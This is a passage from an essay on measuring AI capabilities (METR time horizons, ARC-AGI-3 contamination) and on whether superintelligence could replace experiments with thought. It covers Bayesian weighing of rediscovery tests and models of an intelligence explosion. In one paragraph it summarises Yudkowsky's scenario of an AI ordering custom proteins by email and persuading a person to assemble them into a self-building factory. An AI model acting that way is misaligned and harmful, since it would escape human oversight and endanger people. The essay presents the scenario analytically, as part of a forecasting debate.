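1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours of work.
2. Time skilled people on them, or estimate how long they would take.
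3. Run the model on each task several times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, but only about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. In May 2026, METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

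A model with a horizon of one hour might work for only three minutes. Running it on faster chips would leave the horizon unchanged, so the measure helps separate what a model can do from how quickly it does it. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that writes a working program on its first try from one that tries a thousand programs and submits the one that works.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A long task may consist of many easy steps, and a short one may require an insight that most people never have. If a model does each half-hour step correctly 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete 16 steps, a full working day, about 44% of the time. It could raise its horizon a great deal by making fewer slips, without becoming better at finding new ideas.

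### Training and other uncounted resources

| Test | What it limits or counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timed intelligence test | elapsed time | schooling and practice |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | actions in the game | computing between actions, training |
| ARC Prize's cost per task | money at retail prices | operations, most of the training |
| FrontierMath Erdős | $300 and 72 hours a problem | operations, training |
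| METR's time horizon | human working time | the model's time, money and operations, training |

None of the AI tests counts training separately. Retail prices may recover part of the cost of training, but customers can't tell how much. ARC Prize limits what an outside entrant may spend while solving its puzzles, but doesn't limit the computing or money used to train the models beforehand.

This matters because training can replace work during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly invent puzzles like those in the earlier ARC tests, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Such a model might solve a new puzzle quickly and cheaply because it had already practised on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which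 correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

ARC-AGI-3 reduces this advantage by making the games different from one another and the private games different from the public ones. The foundation used a form of description length to measure similarity, treating two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

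The newest results suggest that practice on one kind of puzzle doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Heavy training on puzzles with fixed examples would explain the gap, but so would a poor memory for long games.

People also bring preparation that isn't counted. The games avoid language and culture, but the foundation assumes players already know about objects, simple geometry and basic physics, including gravity and bouncing. Human testers had decades to learn these things, and some of this knowledge may have come from evolution.

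## What rapid rediscovery would say about forecasts of superintelligence

### The premise that thinking can replace experiments

Some forecasters expect a superintelligence to produce powerful new technology within days or weeks of its arrival. They assume that a good enough mind can work out, from existing data and a few easy observations, what people would need years of experiments to learn. Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is an extreme version of this assumption. Forecasts that AI will take over much office work, or make research a few times faster, don't depend on it.

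In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky still argued that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than people need. His usual example is an AI that designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines. The AI gets this right without years of laboratory trial and error.

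The best argument for the premise is that people leave much evidence unused, as Einstein and Besso did with Mercury's orbit in 1913. In an online discussion, one participant went much further, claiming that a superintelligent Russian peasant in 1900 would easily have developed artificial fertiliser and become rich. The participant argued that modern scientists take in no more information than people did in the past, but have the advantage of theory and other people's observations, which a superintelligence could produce for itself. An opponent replied that the peasant would know nothing of chemistry.

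The history of fertiliser mostly supports the opponent. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, but the chemical company BASF had to test thousands of catalysts to find one cheap enough for a factory. A superintelligence might have needed far fewer tests, but it's hard to see how it could have found a suitable catalyst without any.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he attacks a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and receives its first proteins by courier two days later. He argues that experiments on living things take calendar time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would need a collider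 to learn anything new about subatomic particles. One of his later objections to forecasts of superintelligence is that "intelligences are only one factor in progress" (Kelly, 2017).

Protein folding has since given both sides some support. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods, and Yudkowsky cites this result against critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict them. The program replaced many further experiments, but DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades.

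Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, and guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

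Even titotal, who rejects the claim about the apple, expects an AI to find laws of physics far faster than people did if it has the same information. But he insists that the observations must be "fit for purpose", which often means building special equipment. So the dispute is mostly about how many experiments good thinking can replace, and the answer probably varies a lot between fields.

### Four possible results of a rediscovery test

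If a machine in a test found general relativity using little data and little computing, that would be the best evidence for the premise. It would show that the data contained enough information and that the machine was good at choosing among hypotheses, because a blind search would have taken far too long. But no machine could learn from three video frames that Einstein's theory is better than Newton's, so a realistic success would start from a library of old physics, which contains the results of centuries of experiments. Such a success would show that thought can replace further experiments. Yudkowsky's protein example requires only that, since its AI would know modern biology.

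A rediscovery that used little data but vast computing would support only half of the premise. The data would again have been sufficient, but a theory 20 bits longer might take the same machine a million times as many operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes nearly twelve years. If search methods also became three times as efficient each year, the wait would be about six years. Such a rediscovery would fit a forecast of steady progress much better than one of sudden leaps. Faster chips would finish the same search sooner, but as Hutter's speed cases show, they wouldn't give the machine more evidence.

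A machine might instead succeed only when it has much more data than Einstein had, such as the eclipse measurements of 1919 and the readings of atomic clocks. This would support a weaker premise, that machines can do the theoretical work while observation sets the pace. We can put a limit on the benefit. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and the machine does it instantly, the project speeds up by a factor of

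1 / (1 − s)

If thinking took no time at all, a project that is now 80% thinking would become five times as fast, and one that is half thinking would become only twice as fast. A machine could exceed these limits only by needing fewer experiments, which assumes the stronger premise again.

Failure is the hardest result to interpret. It would support Kelly's view if the machine were excellent at physics, had all the relevant texts and made many attempts, but it would be almost no evidence either way if the machine were as weak as GPT-1900. If any machine succeeds, a superintelligence presumably could too, but a superintelligence might also succeed where today's machines fail.

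### How much a success should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a forecaster thinks the premise has a 30% chance of being true, and that a machine would pass the test 80% of the time if it is. The forecaster also has to estimate how often a machine would pass if the premise is false. Leaked knowledge could cause that, and so could helpful hints or a generous grader. After a success, the probability of the premise is

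0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × q)

where q is the chance of passing if the premise is false.

| Chance of passing if the premise is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 87% | 8% |

A pass provides one bit of evidence for the premise on the first test and four bits on the second. After a pass on the first, poorer test, a forecaster should still think the premise slightly more likely false than true.

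Even with a good test, how much a pass should change a forecast depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. If a company runs the test ten times and announces only the success, the forecaster's belief in the premise should rise only to about 52%, even if ten attempts were certain to produce a pass when the premise is true.

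Four poor tests could together provide the same four bits of evidence as one good test, but only if their errors were independent. They wouldn't be independent if the same leaked book had helped the machine each time.

The starting belief also matters. A sceptic who gives the premise a 5% chance should move to about 46% after a pass on the good test, which is where the first forecaster would be after a pass on the poor test.

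A weak model's failure is little evidence against the premise. If the model would pass 2% of the time when the premise is true and 1% of the time when it is false, a failure lowers the premise's probability from 30% to 29.8%.

All these figures concern whether thought could have replaced experiments in one case, gravity in the 1910s. General relativity is a favourable case, because it became famous partly for how little Einstein relied on new measurements. Other discoveries began with a surprise in a laboratory. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges, and in 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses its electrical resistance near absolute zero, which nobody had predicted. To learn about science in general, a tester would have to choose discoveries at random from a range that includes ones like these.

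### Rediscovery, discovery and mathematics

A rediscovery test is also easier than a real discovery, even if nobody gives the machine a hint. The tester has chosen a problem that has a short answer, and a date when the known facts were nearly enough to find it, whereas working scientists don't know whether their own problem meets either condition.

Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict Neptune, which exists, and Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, which doesn't. A machine that always attributed such anomalies to unseen matter would pass a test based on Neptune and fail one based on Mercury. In the 1860s, finding out whether unseen matter explained Mercury's orbit required a telescope.

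Mathematics is different because proofs don't require observations. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are some evidence that machines can choose well among possible proofs, though nobody has formally checked all of them. They barely change the odds that thought can replace experiments (the likelihood ratio is not far from 1), because mathematicians don't need experiments to prove theorems.

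Mathematics also gives a machine quick feedback, because a program such as Lean can reject a faulty step within seconds. A physicist who wants to know whether starlight bends has to wait for an eclipse. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. In their view, AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields remains slow.

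### Experiments in AI research

The premise matters now for forecasts about AI research itself. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and some forecasters expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which years' worth of AI progress happens in months or less. Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, which uses a lot of computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe two possibilities. If thinking and experiments are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, a sudden supply of AI researchers will run short of computing power and the acceleration will fade. If they are substitutes, researchers with more time to think can choose and design their experiments so well that they need fewer. The second possibility is a weaker version of Yudkowsky's premise. Whitfill and Wu tried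 to measure which holds, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

People spend much of their effort in AI research on ideas that fail. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, and two leading contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. A machine that could tell beforehand which ideas would fail could save much of that time. METR also had six AI models work on the already fast version, with budgets of up to $10,000, but they made only small improvements.

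*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such models to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. But models show signs of getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

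### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. (Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.) In simplified form, their condition is

return to research × research gained per point × 6.5 > 1

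The return to research measures how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The 6.5 comes from how the index rises with computing power, so a one-point gain requires algorithms to be about 15% more efficient (1/6.5). Because ideas get harder to find, maintaining the same pace afterwards requires about 15% more research effort. If the better model by itself increases research effort by more than 15%, progress accelerates.

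Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises productivity by 9%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also think each new point is worth more than the last, so the average over 16 points may understate the current value.

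Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They cite estimates from three areas of AI that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

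The two papers seem to define the return to research the same way, so we can put the higher estimates into Cunningham's formula. The threshold then falls from 15% to between 8% and 13%, and the rough estimate of 9% could be above or below it. This is a good reason not to rely much on the conclusion that the loop is still too weak. Two of Cunningham's team made a similar point in a note for METR (2026), calling the calibration "very loose" and saying they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

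Chan and colleagues name several things that could slow it, including limits on computing power and data, and tasks that AI can't yet do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that earlier models neglected a crucial factor, the time needed for each round of improvement. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, however fast the machines think. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months. Ord finds that this second kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although progress could still be faster than exponential without it.

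The number of AI researchers may matter less than it seems. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that someone must divide the work among them, coordinate it and combine the results. If the ability to do this becomes the bottleneck, extra researchers add little.

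An intelligence explosion in AI research doesn't require thought to replace physical experiments, because AI experiments run on computers. A machine that failed every rediscovery test in physics might still speed up AI research enormously. Whether thought can replace physical experiments becomes important when the resulting superintelligence tries to build something. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, since someone would still have to run experiments, set up supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations.
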